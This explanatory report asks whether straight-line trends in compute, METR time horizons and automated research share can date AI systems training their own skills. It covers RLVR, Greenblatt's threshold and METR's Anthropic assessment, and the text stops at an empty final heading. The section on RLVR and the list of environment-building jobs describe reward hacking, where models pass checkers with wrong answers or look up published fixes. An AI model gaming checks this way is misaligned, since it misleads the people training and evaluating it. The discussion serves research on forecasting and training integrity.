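# Do straight-line trends in AI progress show when AI systems could train their own skills, and would that be AGI?

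## What the graphs show and how AI systems acquire skills

Trend extrapolation is one of the main ways to forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI). A forecaster takes a quantity that has grown steadily for some years, such as the computing power used to train the largest models, plots it against time, and extends the line to estimate when it will reach a chosen level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, list the method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models that project from computing power. Forecasters have used it to date many milestones. This report concerns one of them, when AI systems will take over the training that gives them new expert-level skills, which people now do or direct.

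### Logarithmic graphs and doubling times

On an ordinary vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 110 to 120. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 100 to 200. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year is multiplied by the same factor each time, so it makes a straight line on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, the same numbers make a curve that stays nearly flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

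The doubling time is the time such a quantity takes to double. It stays constant for as long as the line stays straight. Here is a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every six months:

| Time since start | Quantity | Added in the last six months | Height on a logarithmic axis, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 8 | 4 | 3 |
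| 2 years | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 months | 32 | 16 | 5 |
| 3 years | 64 | 32 | 6 |

The third column keeps growing, while the last one rises by one each time. A quantity that starts at y₀ and has doubling time d reaches y = y₀ × 2^(t/d) after time t. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives log₂ y = log₂ y₀ + t/d, the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

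Solving the formula for t gives the date when the quantity reaches a chosen level Y, which is t = d × log₂(Y/y₀). The quantity in the table would reach 1,000 times its starting value after just under ten doublings, or just under five years. To use this method, the forecaster must know Y and assume that d will stay constant.

The table is close to a real case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs and results of AI development, reports in its dataset *Data on AI Models* that the computing power used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling roughly every six months. The line is a little steeper for the leading language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, reports fivefold growth a year since 2020, also stated as a doubling every 5.2 months or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

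### Three families of trend

Forecasts of AI milestones draw on three kinds of trend, the oldest of which is growth in computing power, or "compute". These graphs plot an input to AI development, either the amount of calculation used to train a model or the amount of chip capacity companies buy. The lines can bend. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since.

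The second family of graphs plots measured capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that an exponential curve, which is straight on a logarithmic axis, fits the models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. The tasks are mostly software work that a program can score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure, a single score for general capability that Epoch AI fits from many benchmarks. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024. This trend is straight on an ordinary axis because the score rises by a constant amount each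 year. It has no doubling time, and a forecaster who extends it has to decide how much capability a given number of points represents.

The third family of graphs plots the share of AI research that AI systems do. It comes closest to measuring the milestone but has the shortest record. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) succeed at the tasks its researchers give them, grouped by the time a person would need. It also tracks how the agents' output is divided among the phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. By November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). This success rate only roughly indicates the share of research automated, since researchers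 presumably hand over the tasks they expect an agent to manage. Because a share cannot exceed 100%, it cannot keep doubling, so forecasters look for the date when it crosses some level. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research.

### Pretraining, in-context learning and practice

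A language model contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. With text, the model is trained to predict what comes next, and in getting good at this it learns grammar, facts, programming languages and the usual structure of a mathematical proof. It learns all of this from the record of other people's work, and during pretraining it never tries something and finds out whether it worked.

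A trained model can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt contains three examples of an unfamiliar way of labelling data, the model will usually label a fourth item correctly. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it became widely known with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. It needs very little data and no training run. However, the model's weights do not change, so the gain lasts only while the examples remain in the input, and it tends to be shallow. Putting a chess manual in the prompt gives a weak player rules and advice but does not make it strong, just as reading the manual once would not make a person strong. Strong chess and fluency in a field of mathematics are deep skills, meaning expert-level competence that comes from extensive practice.

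Models can learn by practice in the second stage of training, called post-training, though some post-training methods use imitation instead. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on good examples of a task, and in distillation, it trains on the outputs of a stronger model. Both can pass on a skill that some person or model already has. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks many times, an automatic check marks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make passing attempts more likely. RLVR doesn't require demonstrations, but it does require a reliable way to recognise success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas that have one: mathematics with symbolic or proof-checking software, code with tests, formal logic, factual questions that can be checked against a database, and games that end in a win or a loss.

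Bengio and colleagues say that pretraining needs a lot of data and compute, while post-training is only moderately compute-intensive but "highly labour-intensive". Machine-generated data is reducing that labour. A graph of training compute therefore leaves out much of what goes into adding a skill.

### One task, from prompt to weight update

An RL environment consists of a set of tasks, a setting in which a model attempts them, and a checker that scores the attempts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI around the start of 2026, give the example of a software repository with a bug. The task is a prompt to fix the bug. The setting is a sealed-off computer that holds the code as it stood on a particular day, with tools to read, edit and run it. The checker is a set of tests, some of which fail until the bug is fixed.

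Suppose the model makes 16 separate attempts. Its outputs involve some chance, so the attempts differ. In one, the model edits the wrong file, and in another it finds the fault but breaks something else. The checker runs the tests and gives each attempt a 1 if it passes or a 0 if it fails. If four pass, the average score is 0.25. A common type of algorithm compares each attempt with that average, so passing attempts are 0.75 above it and failing ones are 0.25 below. The algorithm then changes the weights slightly to make the steps in the passing attempts more probable and the steps in the failing ones less so, in proportion to those differences. This process repeats over a great many tasks.

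If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 pass, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. So the model learns from a task only if it already succeeds sometimes but not always. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and some would drop a task once the rate reached about 70%. To take a model from incompetence to expertise, developers need tasks of increasing difficulty, so that practice on easier tasks makes the model able to solve some of the harder ones.

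*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formalises the goal of training as maximising J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], where x is a prompt, y is a response, θ is the model's weights, and R(x, y) is the checker's verdict, 1 or 0. J is the average probability, over prompts and sampled responses, that the checker accepts the response. It does not include whether the response is correct, c(x, y). If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the acceptance rate is the rate of correct answers plus the rate of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and training increases the sum. Models that raise it by producing more of these wrong answers are "reward hacking". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls this the only failure mode of RLVR. That may be true in theory, but it understates the problem, because the people who build environments named resistance to reward hacking as their most important quality criterion.

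### What people do to add a skill

The procedure above runs by itself once people have set it up, which involves roughly six jobs.

1. Notice the gap. Someone has to find out that the model is bad at a thing and decide that the thing is worth the trouble. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, recalls a biologist describing how she judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher at the table replied that a model could easily be trained for that. Very likely so, but it took the biologist to bring it up, and Patel points out that the next laboratory prepares its slides differently.

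2. Write the tasks. This calls for knowledge of the field and a feel for what current models can nearly do, more than for skill in machine learning. The tasks have to vary in difficulty, and someone may have to solve a hard one to make sure it is possible at all. Barber and Denain heard prices of $200 to $2,000 per task, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software work.

3. Build the setting and the checker. A replica of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good copy of a complex product such as Slack, the workplace messaging service, at around $300,000. Checkers are hard in another way. Many programs pass the same tests, and some of them are badly designed.

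4. Guard against cheating. In the repository example a model might look up the published fix, or read later versions of the code that somebody forgot to remove. Builders watch for such tricks, close the loophole and try again, over many rounds.

5. Run the training. Engineers keep the chips busy, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during the run, and swap out tasks that have become too easy.

6. Test the result. High scores on the practice tasks are not enough. Someone has to check the skill on fresh problems, see whether it carries over to neighbouring work, and decide whether the new training goes into the next model.

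Automated skill training would mean AI systems doing all six jobs, mostly without human work. Some are much closer to that than others. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its agents were doing a growing amount of coding and monitoring of training runs, while high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of their output. People still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

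Companies have a financial reason to automate the rest. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. At the prices above, $1 billion would buy between half a million and five million tasks. A billion tasks would cost at least $200 billion, about ten times what Barber and Denain give as OpenAI's projected research compute bill for 2026, so companies can't train on that many while people write them by hand. Management and quality control are currently tighter limits than money. One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but that managing them and controlling the quality of their work is difficult. A bad task is expensive even if it was cheap to write, because training uses about $2,400 of compute on each task, according to an estimate by the company Mechanize.

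The capability graphs already reflect all this labour. The Epoch AI index rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, whose training relied on problems with checkable answers, and by 14 points a year afterwards. When Epoch AI looked for acceleration in separate measures, the three that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers had focused their training and answers are easy to check. The timing suggests that the recent slope is partly due to people who chose skills and built environments for them, though it does not prove that RLVR caused the whole change. A capability score does not separate these people's contribution from the machines'.

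The first question is whether a forecaster can use such a line, for compute, capability or the share of research automated, to work out when those six jobs will stop needing people. The second is whether AI systems that had reached that point would be artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can match or outdo people at most work that has economic value, across many fields. Researchers dispute the definition, including whether an AGI must be able to learn new skills by itself.

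## The view that the date can be read off the trend

No graph plots automated skill training directly, so a forecaster who wants to date it needs a measured proxy. The usual choice is METR's time horizon, which is reasonable because building an RL environment is largely programming, as are most of METR's tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, and if the forecaster can estimate how long a person would take to build an environment, the forecaster can calculate the date. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast for the research group AI Futures Project, call the trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding.

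### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. This is an average on a logarithmic scale, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

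Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, combining two larger collections of tasks with 66 new short tasks. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The enlarged set includes 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

Models then attempt the same tasks. METR connects each model to a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and keeps it working step by step. METR tunes the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers search the runs for reward hacking, and the reviewers decide whether to change the scores. This takes at least a week or two for each model.

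Next comes a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. METR fits one for each model, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis. The curve can take this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, p(t) is the model's predicted chance of success, h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p(t) is 1/2. Setting p(t) to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon, h / 4^(1/k), which is always shorter than h.

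OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a running series of notes on such results. Those two points are enough to fix the curve, with k at about 0.81:

| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
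| 8 hours | 26% |
| 24 hours | 13% |

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds, on average, at about half of the tasks that take people two hours. The two hours refers to human working time, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Success rates vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would probably have been quicker. The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do one each.

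### How fast the horizon has grown

The last step is to plot the horizons of the leading models against their release dates, on a logarithmic axis, and fit a straight line. In March 2025 the line showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision with the larger task set, kept that long-run figure but found much faster growth among recent models. By November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

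| Published | Data | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| January 2026 | Models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 | Updated set with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

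These figures could mean that growth sped up once, around 2024, and has been fairly steady since, rather than speeding up all through 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. The November rate is also tenfold. METR's own January fit for models since 2024 was steeper, but it used only a handful of models.

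The slope also changes little when someone else redoes the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for several things that METR's method leaves out, including failed human attempts and the uncertainty in averages from only a few people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But errors in the horizons matter less for dating a milestone than errors in the slope. If every horizon were off by a factor of 2.3, the date would move by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the November rate.

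### From a horizon to a date

With horizons put into it, the formula for extending a straight line becomes:

time to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold horizon ÷ current horizon)

The same rule, applied in reverse, predicts the horizon on a given date. In January 2026 the leading 50% horizon was about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls applying the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year to that figure, which gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent, faster growth was real, and within two months thought even that was much too low.

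A wrong guess about the threshold has a limited effect on the forecast because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm. If building environments takes a horizon four times as long as the forecaster assumed, the date comes two doublings later, which is about seven months at the current pace. An error in the doubling time is worse because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait proportionally.

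Kokotajlo's revisions in the spring of 2026 show the difference. His milestone was the "Automated Coder", AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. He cut the 80% horizon he thought this would require from three years of work to one, which saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new doubling time of four months. He had also shortened that doubling time from 5.5 months, which saves about 16 months over the 11 doublings between an 80% horizon of about one hour and a working year of 2,000 hours. A straight line with his new numbers would reach the milestone in late 2029. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave his median as mid-2028 because their model allows the doubling time to keep shrinking.

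By August the same group was still extending a trend to a threshold but had changed the measure, partly because nobody could say which horizon, if any, corresponds to the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) now prefer to start from coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers work with AI. They subtract one, since an uplift of one means no speedup, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend it to the level they expect of an Automated Coder.

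### Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made this calculation for something very close to automated skill training. Greenblatt (2025), in the September essay *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, asks when AI systems will be able to build high-quality RL environments mostly by themselves, with people making suggestions. In a footnote, he guesses that engineers take "a few days" to build a new class of good environments, and puts three question marks after the guess. On that guess, AI systems would need a horizon of at least 24 hours, or three working days, at 80% reliability. He expected them to reach this in perhaps three years, around September 2028.

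Requiring 80% reliability rather than 50% makes sense for this kind of work. If an AI system built environments correctly only half the time, people would have to do a lot of checking for reward hacking.

Greenblatt doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. The best 80% horizon at the time was GPT-5's 25 minutes. Twenty-four hours is 57.6 times as long, or about 5.8 doublings, which over three years is one about every six months. A month earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, he had put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. His three years therefore match the 2024 rate. At the 2025 rate, the horizon would reach 24 hours in a little over two years, in October 2027.

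Updating the calculation requires an 80% horizon, but the 27 hours that METR reported in November is a 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, is a firmer starting point. Its first published estimate was 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The 80% horizon would have to grow by a factor of about 23, or about 4.5 doublings, to reach 24 hours.

The other way is to convert the 27-hour 50% horizon to an 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 the ratio was about 14. If the ratio for the latest models is between these, their 80% horizon is between two and five hours. This estimate is rough because the 27 hours comes from a newer set of tasks than the two ratios do.

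| Starting 80% horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Date of a 24-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | 185 days | 5.8 | July 2028 |
| 25 minutes (GPT-5, August 2025) | 135 days | 5.8 | October 2027 |
| 1 hour 3 minutes (Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 131 days | 4.5 | September 2027 |
| 1 hour 3 minutes (Opus 4.6, February 2026) | 3.6 months | 4.5 | June 2027 |
| 2 hours (converted, November 2026) | 3.6 months | 3.6 | December 2027 |
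| 5 hours (converted, November 2026) | 3.6 months | 2.3 | July 2027 |

The updated rows give dates from June to December 2027, nine to 15 months earlier than Greenblatt's. Small corrections to the horizons would barely change these dates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical correction that lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and an error of that size in the starting figure would move the date by about a month.

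The published doubling times describe 50% horizons, so applying them to 80% horizons requires care. METR considers the two trends very similar, but from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6 the 50% horizon grew faster. The 80% horizon rose from 25 to 63 minutes in six months, a doubling every four and a half months. The comparison is loose because the two models' figures come from different versions of the task set. With a doubling every four and a half months, the 80% horizon would reach 24 hours around October 2027, still inside the range.

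One estimate implies that AI systems have already crossed the threshold. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a reconstruction that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons and gives 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, apparently at 80% success. Naam argues that this figure is far too high for real work. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's testing, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, and in November the longest 50% horizon METR reported for a public model was 27 hours.

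A 24-hour horizon in 2027 might not be enough for AI systems to train their own skills. Greenblatt wrote "at least", so 24 hours is a minimum, and the calculation gives the earliest date on his assumptions, not the most likely one. His definition also allows people to make suggestions. The AI would write the tasks and build the setting and the checker, but someone may still have to notice which skill is missing and judge whether the training worked. That judgment may not improve as fast as task length. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

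### Why better environments may already be "priced in"

Extending a trend line also assumes that progress will stay on it, but it seems that better training environments could speed progress up. In 2025 some people told Greenblatt that AI companies had scaled up reinforcement learning on poor environments because good ones were hard to buy quickly. They argued that capabilities would jump once the companies had good ones.

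Greenblatt replied that such improvements were already "priced in", a finance term for news that a share price reflects before it happens. He thought that better environments had produced a substantial part of the progress of late 2024 and 2025, so the trend already included their effect and would flatten without further improvements of the same kind. On this account, a steady trend is the sum of many advances, each of which looks to the people working on it like the one that will break the trend. Companies keep finding these advances only because they put exponentially growing effort into the search. If researchers had no promising ideas left to try, Greenblatt would take that as a sign of a coming slowdown.

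Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data) is worth only about half a year of progress. A team that made training four times as efficient could reasonably call that extraordinary, but the field needs the equivalent of two such gains every year, from more chips or better methods, to stay on the trend line. Greenblatt also discounted the rumours that OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad came from a large internal advance in checking answers. He guessed that the advance was real but worth less than three months of progress in agentic software engineering.

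Greenblatt had some evidence from his own failed prediction. Earlier in 2025, he had thought it plausible that a rapid scale-up of reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August. The scale-up happened, along with several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, but GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump.

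Greenblatt argues that a new focus on environments would not necessarily push progress above the trend, even if companies had only just begun to take them seriously and the trend so far included little of their benefit. The people and money would have to come from some other project that was probably not much worse. Companies shift effort between areas all the time, and those shifts helped produce the trend. Progress would exceed it only if environments were both neglected and a much better use of resources than the alternatives, and he saw little public evidence that they were.

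One commenter on the essay distrusted this style of argument because it resembles the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all available information. AI companies are short of people and of chances to test ideas, so they may leave good options unused for some time. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker for environments that people build than for those that AI systems build. Companies were already buying many human-built environments while METR was collecting its data. AI systems that build environments unaided would be a new supply of labour, and the record up to 2025 does not show how large its effect would be.

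Greenblatt accepts that trends can break. He counts perhaps two massive breaks in about 20 years. The first was deep learning at scale, starting with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, and the second, which he is less sure of, was large-scale pretraining, starting with GPT-1 in 2018. That suggests one break a decade, though he would also accept one every seven years or one every 20. If breaks come at random, once a decade on average, the chance of at least one is about 10% in any single year and about 26% within three years. He also allows that the curve may be about to level off or may already be bending upwards.

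### Why AI help should grow gradually

Greenblatt saw no particular reason to expect a critical level at which AI systems begin building good environments for themselves and pull away from the trend. Before AI systems can build excellent environments alone, they will be able to help people build mediocre ones, and he thought they were probably already doing so. By the time a system could do the whole job, much of the gain from automating it would already have come gradually and shown up in the trend as ordinary progress.

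He adds that the horizon required probably depends on how difficult the environment is. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours, which is within the range converted above for late 2026, could reliably build environments that take an engineer three hours. At the current rate, the horizon would then double every 3.6 months, first reaching environments that take six hours, then those that take 12, and then the kind in Greenblatt's footnote, which take 24 hours, or three working days. AI systems would therefore be able to build many easier environments before they reached the 24-hour horizon needed for this demanding class.

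Abrupt changes can still occur at a smaller scale. Another commenter described one at work, where Anthropic's Claude became able to handle routine code reliably with the release of one particular version. The models before and after it seemed to make less difference. The commenter suspected that every codebase has a model that makes this difference. If the change happens at a different time for each codebase, many sudden local changes can add up to a smooth overall curve. The same could be true across kinds of environment.

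Greenblatt accepts that AI systems that generate their own training could in principle make growth faster than exponential, by the same mechanism as AI systems that automate research in general. He expected the effect to build up slowly and had seen little sign of it over the previous year, though he admitted it would be hard to detect. A reader of the copy on Redwood Research's site asked why, if substantial gains from automating this work were likely, they didn't affect his estimate more. The question is fair, because even gains that are too gradual to cause a sudden jump can steepen the line if they keep growing, so that each step up takes less time than the one before.

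### The reply that the trend is short and noisy

The most direct criticism of the method came from a commenter who shared most of Greenblatt's conclusions. The commenter also tends to believe in straight lines, but pointed out that METR's line was noisy and measured something other than what people care about. The commenter added that it covered only about two years without GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose figures are very uncertain, while trends such as Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, lasted for decades. The commenter thought a slowdown by 2027 was more likely than a speed-up, but still called METR's graph the best empirical evidence on timelines.

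The point about length has since weakened. The models starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 now span more than three and a half years, and METR's November figures show no slowdown.

Noise still makes the predicted date uncertain by months. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days. Starting from Opus 4.6, the horizon would reach 24 hours in June 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2028 at the slower one. Single measurements are far less certain than the slope. Cotra gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also compared the step from three minutes to 30 with the step from 30 minutes to five hours, and found that equal steps on the graph may not be equally hard.

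Greenblatt's original calculation extrapolated about two years of usable data three years ahead. The updated one extrapolates more than three and a half years of data about one year ahead, which is a safer use of the same trend, provided that a 24-hour horizon is enough for AI systems to train their own skills.

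## The view that progress will run ahead of the straight line

The straight-line dates are based on a fixed doubling time, but some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink, which they call superexponential growth. One argument for this is based on the skills that long tasks require, and another on AI systems speeding up AI research. METR tried to measure that speedup inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

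### The argument from finite skills

Suppose an AI system can do most tasks that take a person a day but few that take ten days. It presumably lacks some skill that matters over ten days but seldom over one, such as reliably knowing which parts of a project are finished. People have a limited number of such skills, and most of them probably matter even in fairly short tasks. A system therefore has a lot to learn to get from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, but less to get from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Beyond tasks of a few years, there may be nothing left to learn.

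If models pick up missing skills at a steady rate, and each further gain in task length requires fewer new skills, the horizon grows faster and faster. Suppose models acquire ten skills a year, and that going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes 20 new skills, going from eight hours to 64 takes ten more, and going from 64 hours to 512 takes another five. These eightfold gains take two years, one year and six months, so the doubling time falls from eight months to two even though the rate of learning stays the same. A system that has the last skill can handle a task of any length, so its horizon is infinite.

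In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR grants the end point. It accepts as a good argument that an AGI would have an infinite horizon, and that growth must therefore become superexponential eventually. The hard part is to say when, and by how much. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time of the one before, then n doublings take d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r) months. Here is that formula applied to an 80% horizon of two hours in November 2026, a cautious reading of METR's latest figures, with a first doubling of 3.6 months:

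| Target 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Months at a constant doubling time | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if each doubling is 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 3.6 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 6.4 | 23 | 18 | 14 |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 10 | 36 | 23 | 16 |
| Any length | unlimited | never | 36 | 18 |

The upward bend brings Greenblatt's 24-hour threshold forward by two or three months, and a threshold of one working year forward by 12 to 20 months. Forecasts of distant milestones are therefore very sensitive to an assumption that nobody has much data on. METR warns that changing this one parameter can move the first Automated Coder in the AI Futures Project's model from 2028 to 2050. Lifland and colleagues said they started from coding uplift instead partly because people disagree about this parameter.

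The weakest assumption is that models learn skills at a steady rate. Skills that matter only in long projects may be harder to learn, because good examples are rare and each practice attempt takes longer. If the extra difficulty grows fast enough, it cancels the predicted speed-up and the line stays straight. Another objection, that skills come in degrees, changes little, because the argument works as well with amounts of improvement as with whole skills. For example, a model might go from 50% of human level to 60% and then 70% without ever lacking the skill entirely.

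The horizon also becomes infinite partly because it is measured against people. If chess programs were measured by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them, the figure would have climbed steadily for years and then become infinite once no grandmaster could win, even though the programs were improving no faster than before. Very long tasks raise a similar difficulty, because METR bases task lengths on successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but calling it a seven-year task understates its difficulty, because many other skilled mathematicians had tried and failed. A system that succeeded at half of all such tasks might match the best people while its horizon was still finite.

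These arguments don't show that the trend will bend upward early. If a 24-hour time horizon is enough for building training environments, a straight-line trend reaches that point without the horizon having to become infinite. The finite-skills argument changes the forecast date only if doubling times are already getting shorter, which has to be measured.

### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

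When METR first published its horizon trend in 2025, people who expected AI to speed up its own development thought the effect so far was a few percent, too small to see in the data. Anthropic now describes a larger effect. It writes in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is speeding up its work, though it adds that fully autonomous self-improvement is not inevitable.

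METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the size of the effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

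The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted each model's score against the date it became available. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date when most employees got access. It then compared the slopes before and after October 2025. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the assessment, gives them as about 15 points a year before and about 29 after.

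| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is more troubling because it comes largely from changing the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR's judgement of "about twice"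 therefore rests on more than the index, and its team was not unanimous.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is a share of the extra pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old rate, the extra is 0.9, and 80% of that gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. METR also found that AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by themselves, although researchers described "signs of life". So the acceleration mostly comes from people working with AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

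### What outsiders can check

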